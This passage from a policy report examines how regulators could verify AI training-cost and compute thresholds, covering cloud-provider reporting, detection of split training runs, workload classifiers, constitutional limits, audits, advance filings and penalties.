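The proposal separates record keeping from verification. Record keeping mostly means storing data that providers already collect, so that a regulator can ask for it later. Providers hold bills, measurements of chip use, and customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and they meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Verification takes more work, because the provider compares what a customer does with what the customer has declared. For example, if a customer rents 70 million GPU-hours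 and says it is training seven unrelated small models, the provider could see whether the chips had worked as seven groups or as one, because chips that train one model together constantly exchange data.

A provider could also refuse to host a run above the threshold until the customer proved that it had notified the government. Heim and colleagues present all this as a concept that needs more legal and technical work.

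A single provider cannot catch a developer that splits a run across several providers. Banks have the same problem with structuring, in which a customer breaks a large transaction into smaller ones below the reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form, so that someone can add the reports together.

### Adding up the pieces

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) turn this idea into a procedure that covers runs split into successive or simultaneous jobs, and training disguised as other work.

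1. Each provider measures every large job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job that is above the set level on all three counts as training, as does any job the customer declares to be training. A job above one or two of the levels counts as "potentially training". The level for total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in American rules.
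2. The flagged jobs are grouped by customer, which requires providers to have verified who their customers are.
3. Within each group, successive jobs are added together over every possible period between the first and the last.
4. Simultaneous jobs are added together if they exchange more than a set amount of data. A final sum combines successive and simultaneous jobs.
5. A regulator inspects the customer if any sum reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined rate is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years.

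Suppose a developer splits the 10^26-operation baseline run into 20 successive jobs of 5 × 10^24 operations and places them with three providers. No provider sees the whole run, but each job is five times the screening level, so all 20 are flagged, and together they add up to 10^26 operations.

The rate matters because a developer could make each job smaller than 10^24 operations. However many jobs it used, it would still need about 29,000 H100s running at once to finish the baseline run in 100 days. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years takes only about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the rate limit were near that level, a developer could split its run and stay under the limit only if it was prepared to wait three years for the model.

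Seferis and Fist consider that safe enough, because developers are in a hurry. They assume that nobody wants to spend more than about 18 months on a run, and that 100 days is typical. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives a formula that supports them. A long run is pointless once a rival can start later, with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. If chips improve by 1.37 times a year per dollar, training methods by 3 times, and spending grows by 3.5 times, the longest sensible run is:

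1 / (ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5) = 0.38 years

That is about four and a half months. The formula describes developers competing at the frontier, and a developer that wanted a model for its own narrow purpose might be willing to wait longer. Rahman also calculates that the limit would rise to about two years if regulation sharply slowed the whole industry.

### Weak points in the method

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer trying to disguise training can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. This argument is convincing for the total amount of computation, but they did not build a detector or try one on records from a real cluster.

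Simultaneous jobs are harder to detect. Machines training one model normally exchange an amount of data comparable to the size of the model after every step, which is easy to notice between two data centres. Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if a developer can train the parts with almost no communication between them. They considered this unproven for frontier models because the experiments they cite used only 32 chips. But Rahman's simulation, extrapolated from much smaller runs, suggests that training spread across many sites could exceed existing computation thresholds without internet monitoring revealing it.

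The procedure would also flag many innocent customers. Renting 2,700 H100s all year costs about $47 million at $2 an hour, and many AI companies spend that much. A company that only runs a chatbot could be flagged too, because one high measurement is enough to classify a job as "potentially training". The sums also have no time limit, so a company that trained 20 unrelated models of 5 × 10^24 operations each over several years would eventually reach 10^26.

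Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. But the regulator would get a list of large AI companies, most of which it could already name. The useful evidence would come from the inspection, which could show whether each job started from the checkpoint that the previous one saved.

The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run. Heim and colleagues name nine very large cloud and internet companies but leave out specialists such as Nebius. Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't matter, which is true as long as every provider reports. If even one doesn't, perhaps because it is in another country, every total is incomplete. Report sharing is also the least developed part of the scheme. Seferis and Fist say it is only partly in place and consider the main obstacle political.

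The procedure also adds up each customer's jobs separately, so if one company trains a base model and another finishes it, the provider won't count their work as a single run. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of their identifying information. They suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, in which the bank investigates who ultimately owns or controls a customer. This would reveal that two customers are subsidiaries of the same parent, but not that two independent companies have an informal agreement.

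### Can a provider tell training from other work?

Step 1 uses simple cut-offs, but providers could also train a classifier to recognise workloads. Heim and colleagues cite one that was 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart when nobody was trying to hide them. They caution that a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a classifier can detect AI training that has been deliberately disguised. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and does not look at the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them.

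| Condition | Training correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All chip models together | 98.2% (overall accuracy) |
| Disguises new to the classifier, average | 95.2% |
| New disguises using several chips | 99.6% to 100% |
| Evader has studied the classifier, before retraining | 6% to 100% |
| Evader has studied an earlier version, after retraining on similar disguises | 43% to 87% |

The 98.2% figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as covering all the runs and in another as a baseline that excludes disguised runs. The classifier also mislabelled about 3% of non-training work as training. It based each judgement on only 30 seconds of readings, so months of data on one customer should give a more reliable answer, unless that customer's work has some unusual feature that misleads the classifier every time.

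The lower rows suggest that a provider would have to keep the classifier secret and retrain it often. The results for several chips are encouraging, but the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The figures also rest on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable for rented chips because the provider controls the machines.

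For a training-cost threshold, a classifier that separates training from other work solves only part of the problem. It would expose a customer that trained a model while claiming to forecast the weather. But a known AI developer trains models all the time and has no reason to deny it. Any dispute with that developer would be over which jobs belong to the same model, which the classifier cannot determine.

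### A version of the test in dollars

Seferis and Fist count operations, but their procedure would need few changes to count dollars. A regulator could multiply each customer's chip-hours by the price the law specifies, flag jobs worth more than $1 million, and inspect any customer whose jobs add up to more than $100 million. If three providers reported 30 million, 25 million and 17 million H100 hours for one customer, the total at $2 an hour would be $144 million.

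Valuing every hour at the legal price is more complicated than adding up the invoices, but it avoids the distortions from long contracts and related-party prices that make invoices unreliable. It also doesn't require an assumed utilisation rate, which an operation count needs unless the provider measures the chips' activity directly.

A customer's total across providers would still include much more computing than the law counts. For example, a regulator would have inspected MiniMax because of its total R&D computing, then cleared it under New York's 2025 definition because its final runs cost far less. A low total is more conclusive, because a customer whose hours at every provider are worth a total of $60 million cannot have done a $100 million run on rented chips.

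### When the developer owns its chips

A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to the part of the company that runs its data centres, so that the company could not avoid them by calling its usage internal. This would close the legal gap, but the records would come from the company under suspicion.

Rahman and Tajdari treat this as the harder case for their classifier because the owner controls all the software and could send false readings. Their results therefore hold only if the chips have protections that the owner cannot defeat. Those protections would have to secure the readings, the channel that carries them and the monitoring software, and developing them is still a research problem.

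Rahman notes that frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide from satellites and grid operators. A regulator can therefore often estimate how much computing power a company has, even if it cannot tell what the company uses it for.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. That level was too high for this purpose, because a cluster less than a third that size could do the baseline run in a few months.

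Chip tracking would give a more exact figure. Under the registry that Rahman describes, owners would report when they acquired, transferred or scrapped AI chips. The number of registered chips would limit the hours a company could have used. Asset registers also set such a limit, but they rely on the company to produce all its purchase orders. Servers at known locations could also roughly locate future chips by timing their replies to signals. Most chips already in use could not be located this way, so this gap would last until they wore out.

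Forensic accountants can look for missing hours by following payments. If a developer paid $30 million to a cloud company that never reported it as a customer, the regulator has found either a provider outside the scheme or a customer using another name. Large hardware purchases also leave traces. Rahman estimates that doing 10^26 operations at small, scattered sites would take several billion dollars' worth of equipment, which a private company could hardly buy unnoticed. Spending that much to avoid writing a safety protocol would also make no sense for a model that costs $140 million to train in one place.

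Whistleblowers may be the cheapest source of information, because they need no new technology. A covert run across many sites would need staff to install and maintain the machines, and Rahman points out that any of these workers could report it. He suggests a programme like that of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The RAISE Act as passed set a maximum penalty of $10 million for a first violation, which would give an informant $1 million to $3 million. The 2026 amendment lowered that maximum to $1 million, so the reward would be at most $300,000, which may not be enough to make someone risk a career in a small industry.

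Insiders would also be better at exposing some kinds of avoidance than others. An engineer would know if the company had understated a run's GPU-hours, but might not know what price the finance department had assigned to those hours, or that anyone could dispute that price.

### What the Constitution allows providers to report

An American monitoring scheme would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, and the First, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Lu (2025) concludes in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that whether a scheme would do so depends mainly on what providers have to hand over.

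The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't stop the government from collecting usage figures from computing providers. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of computing purchased and used the same way.

The privacy question is different for training data and model weights, especially if the customer has encrypted them. Lu argues that encryption can create a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as locking a briefcase does. Courts have not settled this for cloud storage, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption does not create such an expectation.

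A provider that searches customers' data mainly on the government's behalf can become a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the provider too. Lu draws on cases about child sexual abuse material, in which courts have accepted laws that require companies to report what they find, partly because those laws do not require them to search. A duty to report known usage would therefore be legally safer than a duty to examine what customers are training.

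Under the First Amendment, the government can generally require companies to disclose commercial information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a statement of when a training run took place and how much computing it used would qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a model could be used maliciously might not. She also argues that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt its customers' data would probably be unconstitutional.

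Most of Seferis and Fist's procedure is on the safer side of these lines because it uses hours, rates and traffic volumes. The label "potentially training" is closer to an opinion, so it would be prudent for providers to report the measurements and leave the labelling to the regulator.

The legal status of the detailed chip readings in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is less certain. The readings reveal no content, but a developer could compare them to the thermal imaging in *Kyllo v. United States*, where the Supreme Court held that police had carried out a search by measuring heat from a house. The comparison is imperfect because that decision relied heavily on the special protection of the home. Inspecting checkpoints would need separate legal authority, such as a warrant or a statutory right to see the developer's own records.

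### Do American providers have to know their customers?

All these totals depend on a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to verify who its customers are. Biden's order would have introduced one for foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

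In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* stated that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government. Providers probably collect some of this information anyway, particularly from their largest customers, but CNAS does not consider this a substitute for a formal system.

This may have changed since. According to CNAS, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim final rule on November 16 to address remote access by Chinese companies. How much the rule helps enforce a training-cost threshold depends on whether it also makes providers verify domestic customers, because a California developer that splits a run among three American cloud providers is a domestic customer of each.

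## Which audit and disclosure rules would make the checks work?

A regulator can compare a developer's cost figure with logs, bills and provider reports only if the law makes the developer state a figure, keep the records behind it and hand them over. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed imposed none of these duties on a developer that put its own costs below $100 million. They also made the developer's own assessment part of the legal test, so a developer might have been protected even if its figure later proved too low.

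### When is a wrong figure lawful?

In the text of SB 1047 that AGORA reproduces, the phrase "as reasonably assessed by the developer" follows the main test's reference to average market prices. It may therefore cover only the price of computing, which would leave the number of GPU-hours as an ordinary question of fact. But in the bill's fine-tuning test the phrase follows "the cost", which suggests that the developer assesses the whole cost.

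To enforce the bill, the attorney general would have had to sue. The party that sues in a civil case normally has to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. Here, the attorney general would have had to prove that the law covered the model, which depended on a reasonable assessment of the training cost. That would have meant showing both that the run cost more than $100 million and that a reasonable developer would not have put the cost below that.

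Suppose the developer of the baseline run collects twelve published prices before training, records that it left out two clouds because they had no chips available, and averages the other ten. The average is $1.40 per GPU-hour, which puts the run's cost at $98 million. An expert for the state averages fifteen prices, gets $1.60, and puts the cost at $112 million. The expert's figure may be better, but if both selections are defensible, the developer has probably broken no law. A competitor could report the same $98 million after trying different sets of prices until the total fell below $100 million, but its spreadsheets would be evidence against it.

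This protection makes sense for prices, which even professional index firms calculate differently, but it makes little sense for GPU-hours, which the developer's job scheduler has recorded. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would allow estimates when precise information is not practically attainable, and a legislature could use the same distinction to assign the burden of proof. If a developer used official prices and filed its calculation before training, the state would have to prove that the hours were wrong. A developer that filed nothing would have to prove that its cost was below the threshold, which seems fair because the developer holds the logs.

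### Filing before the run starts

Requiring developers to file a notice before a large run begins would prevent several kinds of gaming that depend on hindsight. The notice would state the planned number of operations, the chips and their provider, the start date, and any earlier model whose weights the run will start from. The developer could not then backdate the start to a cheaper month or reclassify an expensive run as an experiment afterward. The regulator would also know which cloud companies to ask for records while the companies still had those records. The developer would have to update the notice if the run grew.

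The EU's AI Act similarly requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold or learning that it will. However, only providers that accept they are above the threshold will send this notice. To hear from the others, a legislature would need to set a reporting threshold below the one at which safety duties begin.

A reporting line of $50 million would be reasonable, since outside estimates become inconclusive at about that level. The developer of a $140 million run would have to hide $40 million to escape the duties of a $100 million threshold. To avoid filing as well, it would have to hide $90 million, or 64% of its GPU-hours at a fixed price, and a gap that large would be much harder to reconcile with a provider's bills. An honest developer would have little reason to avoid the lower line, because crossing it would only require paperwork.

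The number of extra filings would be small. If a developer trains one flagship model a year and its costs grow 2.4 times a year, the chance that it ever has a model between $50 million and $100 million is:

ln(100 / 50) / ln(2.4) = 0.79

About four in five developers would therefore file once before the safety duties applied to them. A company with a steady budget of $70 million would file for every model.

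### An itemised account of the run

An itemised accounting report would expose what a developer leaves out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would require a separate entry for each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would contain:

- the activity and its purpose
- any reliance on free, open resources
- whether the developer did the work solely to reduce risk
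- any estimates, with the reasons for them
- the calculation
- the final cost and computation

The table shows a shortened example for a developer that claims a training cost of $90 million, with computing priced at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Activity | GPU-hours | Cost | Developer's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 40 million | $80m | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 million | $10m | Counted |
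| Generating training data | 4 million | $8m | Left out as research |
| Second version, never released | 6 million | $12m | Left out as discarded |
| Teaching the model to refuse criminal requests | 1 million | $2m | Left out as safety work |
| Total | 56 million | $112m | $90m counted |

The entries let a regulator see that the result depends on whether $20 million of data generation and discarded training is counted, which the $90 million total alone would not show. *Practical Principles* would count both, for a total of $110 million, while New York's 2025 definition probably would not. An auditor can also compare the reported total of 56 million GPU-hours with the provider's records.

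If the regulator published reference prices, the developer could report GPU-hours by chip and month instead of dollars. The regulator would calculate the cost, so the developer could not choose among price quotes.

A report is hard to check if the developer has deleted the logs. SB 1047 required developers to keep their safety protocols, test results and audit reports for as long as a covered model was available, plus five years. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents. Neither rule mentions scheduler logs, computing contracts or price quotes. Developers should also keep records longer when they train in stages, because a base model trained for $80 million in 2027 might become part of a $150 million model in 2030. The retention period should therefore restart whenever the developer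 builds on the model.

SB 1047 put one record-keeping duty on computing providers that did not depend on the developer's own cost figure. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of a large cluster had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, source of payment and IP addresses, and assess whether the customer meant to train such a model. The operator had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. It did not have to record how many hours the customer used, and the duty applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same high threshold as in President Biden's order.

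### What would an auditor examine?

An independent audit is the best protection against false reporting, because someone outside the company sees the original records. But California's and Illinois's bills require audits of safety practices, and the stated scope of those audits doesn't include the threshold calculation.

SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2026, of compliance with its section on developers' safety duties. The cost test was in a different section, but an auditor at a company with one covered model could still have asked why the company treated its other models as exempt, since failing to have a safety protocol for a covered model would have been a violation. A company that claimed to have no covered models would never have had to hire an auditor.

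California's legislature considered audits again in 2025. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), described amendments that would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer included it, and the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the omission among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

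New York's amended law does not require audits either, but it gives a state office some power to fill the gap. The office decides what information large frontier developers must include in their ownership statements, and it can consider further reporting rules that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps use these powers to request training records, but probably not from a company that denies being a frontier developer.

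Akerman, a law firm, notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. Illinois enacted an AI safety law on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, starts the audits on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The tests for who qualifies, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, are in a separate section of definitions.

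California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register could make it easier to find a competent auditor and report a bad one, but it does not by itself require any developer to be audited.

The European Commission has the strongest power to investigate a company that claims to be below a threshold. Under the AI Act, it can request documents and other information from any provider of a general-purpose model, including models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Providers must normally document the computation they used for training, although the Act exempts many openly released models unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission can therefore ask a provider that reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations how it reached that figure. It has no reason to ask about cost, because the EU's threshold is measured in operations.

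| Law or bill | Independent audit | Would anyone check the threshold figure? | Does it reach a developer that claims to be below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yearly from 2026 | Only indirectly, for a company with another covered model | No, apart from providers' customer records |
| SB 53 | None | No explicit duty | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | None | Only if the state office adds a rule | Probably not |
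| Illinois law | Yearly from 2028 | Only indirectly | No |
| AB 1405 | Register of auditors only | No | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can investigate | Yes, for computation | Yes, if it provides a general-purpose model |

In the three states, a developer above 10^26 operations but below $500 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, while one that claims to be below 10^26 operations doesn't have to.

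### Penalties, insiders and split runs

The three state laws prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its safety framework. It is unclear whether a false figure for cost or computation counts as either, so a cost threshold would need its own ban on false figures, in both the initial filing and later answers to the regulator. The state laws make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cost rule should do the same. Otherwise, a developer could be fined for an honest disagreement about average prices.

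The fine also has to be large enough to deter cheating. If a developer can save $2 million by staying below the threshold and expects a one-in-five chance of discovery, the fine must exceed $10 million for cheating to lose money on average. The three states cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect information in response to a formal request.

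SB 1047 had larger penalties but capped them at a share of the model's computing cost, so even a developer that admitted it was above the threshold had a reason to understate that cost. Reporting $101 million instead of $140 million would have lowered the maximum for a first violation from $14 million to $10.1 million. The penalty also applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer just failed to publish a safety protocol, the attorney general could have sought a court order but not this penalty.

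Whistleblowers can expose false logs, but existing AI-specific protections mostly cover the wrong employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text uses the same definition. That definition would usually exclude an engineer who runs the cluster or an accountant who chose the prices. New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision of its own, according to Morrison Foerster. General whistleblower laws may still help. California's protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law.

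SB 1047 protected a wider group of employees, but only at developers of covered models and their contractors. An employee who reported that a $98 million figure was false might therefore have had to prove that the model was covered before the bill protected her. A better rule would protect anyone who reports that a company above the lower reporting threshold has given a false figure.

An anti-avoidance rule could stop a developer from splitting the work to stay below the threshold, which accurate records alone do not do. Advance notices would make it easier to prove the developer's purpose. If a company files a plan for a $180 million run and withdraws it, and two of its subsidiaries then file plans for $90 million each, the regulator has good evidence that they split the work to avoid the threshold.

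### Should cost and computation count separately?

The California and New York bills applied only to models that met both a cost test and a computation test, so a developer could avoid them by getting below either threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would let either test trigger duties, and argues that each would then also serve as a backup if the other figure were wrong. For example, a developer that buys services from another company may not know how much computation they used, but it has an invoice for what they cost.

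A separate compute threshold is a weaker backup against false logs than the paper suggests. Cost and computation can both be calculated from GPU-hours, so a developer that hides a third of its hours can lower both figures by a third. The compute threshold works much better against an artificially low price, which doesn't change the number of operations.

The usual objection is that separate tests would cover companies that the legislature meant to spare. Suppose chips deliver 1.37 times as much computation per dollar each year, the rate Rahman used to calculate the longest sensible training run. The cost of the baseline run would fall from $140 million to $100 million in about 13 months, and to $29 million in five years. Chip rents rose in 2026, so the fall may take longer. A startup that spent $29 million on such a run would be exempt under joined tests, but under separate tests it would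 have the same duties as a company that spent $1 billion.

Separate tests would also widen coverage immediately. On the baseline assumptions, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the cost test would apply well before the computation test. A developer with 30% utilisation instead of 40% would reach $100 million at about 5.3 × 10^25 operations. It would therefore take on safety duties at a smaller training run than a more efficient competitor, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to regulate powerful models.

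However, it is not obvious that the $29 million run should be exempt. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2031 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same number today, because training methods improve. The case for exempting it is stronger if the law is meant to protect small companies from compliance costs than if it is meant to prevent harm from capable models.

A compromise would require a filing if a model passes either test, but impose safety duties only if it passes both. *Practical Principles* takes no position on which duties a threshold should trigger, so its recommendation allows this. The startup would only have to file an itemised report. A developer with 10^26 operations could still argue for a low price, but it would have to make that argument to the regulator.

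### Who would do the audits?

Verifying training costs would take less work if developers could simply declare that a model was above the threshold. A company that has spent $1 billion on a model gains nothing from proving the exact figure, so it could accept the safety duties and skip the itemised report. Auditors could then concentrate on developers that report costs between $50 million and $100 million.

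Cost records are commercially sensitive. Competitors can use GPU-hours and token counts to work out how efficiently a developer trains its models, and *Practical Principles* acknowledges that sharing such information with regulators creates a security risk. Illinois' engrossed text lets a developer make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. These restrictions may be workable for an audit of safety documents, but they would seriously hinder a cost audit, in which the auditor may need to match thousands of scheduler entries with bills from several providers. The providers could solve this by sending their totals directly to the auditor, who could compare them with the logs on the developer's premises.

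The auditor also needs to be independent. Illinois' text prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. There are few frontier developers, so a specialist audit firm might depend on one of them for much of its income. SB 1047 left the details of auditor independence to later regulations and capped auditors' penalties at $100,000 per violation, which is a weak deterrent if an audit contract is worth millions. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors and charging developers for the work.

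Few people have all the skills a threshold audit would need. Illinois' text requires audit firms to have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety, but that expertise is of limited use in checking a lease or a cloud contract. An accountant, meanwhile, may not know how to tell whether a training job continued from an earlier checkpoint. The audit would need an accountant and a cluster engineer to work together, and the engineer would probably have worked for one of the few companies that run such clusters.

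### Would revenue or research spending be easier to audit?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 contained useful criteria for comparing the alternatives. It would have required the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to consider whether companies could tell before training that they were covered, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

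A company knows its previous year's revenue before it starts a training run, and the figure is usually in its audited accounts. Outsiders can verify a publicly listed company's revenue, but private companies often publish little. The ownership statements in New York and Illinois do not expressly require a revenue figure, although the agencies that receive them could ask for one.

A revenue test has its own loopholes. The state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that grows from $450 million one year to $3 billion the next has lighter duties until the second year ends. A company might also delay a contract's start from December to January to stay below $500 million for another year. Revenue is also open to dispute when a developer sells through a cloud company. If customers pay $600 million for the model and the cloud company keeps 20%, the developer could try to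 report $480 million. The laws refer to "gross" revenue, which supports the higher figure, but New York's text does not define the term. As the Spanish tax evidence showed, some firms also understate their revenue to avoid closer monitoring.

These tricks matter less under the current laws than they would under an all-or-nothing threshold, because developers with lower revenue still have the lighter duties, including reporting critical safety incidents.

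A yearly total for R&D computing is closer to what a training-cost threshold is meant to measure, and it would cover a well-funded startup with no sales. But companies often use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so the total depends on how they divide the spending. A company that spends $160 million on computing would report $112 million if it assigned 70% to research, but $96 million if it assigned 60%. An auditor could check the split against scheduler logs, but would again have to rely on the names engineers gave their jobs.

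Counting all computing costs, including those of serving customers, would remove that choice. The regulator could add up the GPU-hours from providers and the company's own data centres and apply official prices. As with R&D spending, the law would still need a computation test for individual models, here to exempt companies that run large chatbots but train only small models. A company could also stay below the limit by moving the computing that serves its customers to a separate business, unless the law counted affiliates' computing too.
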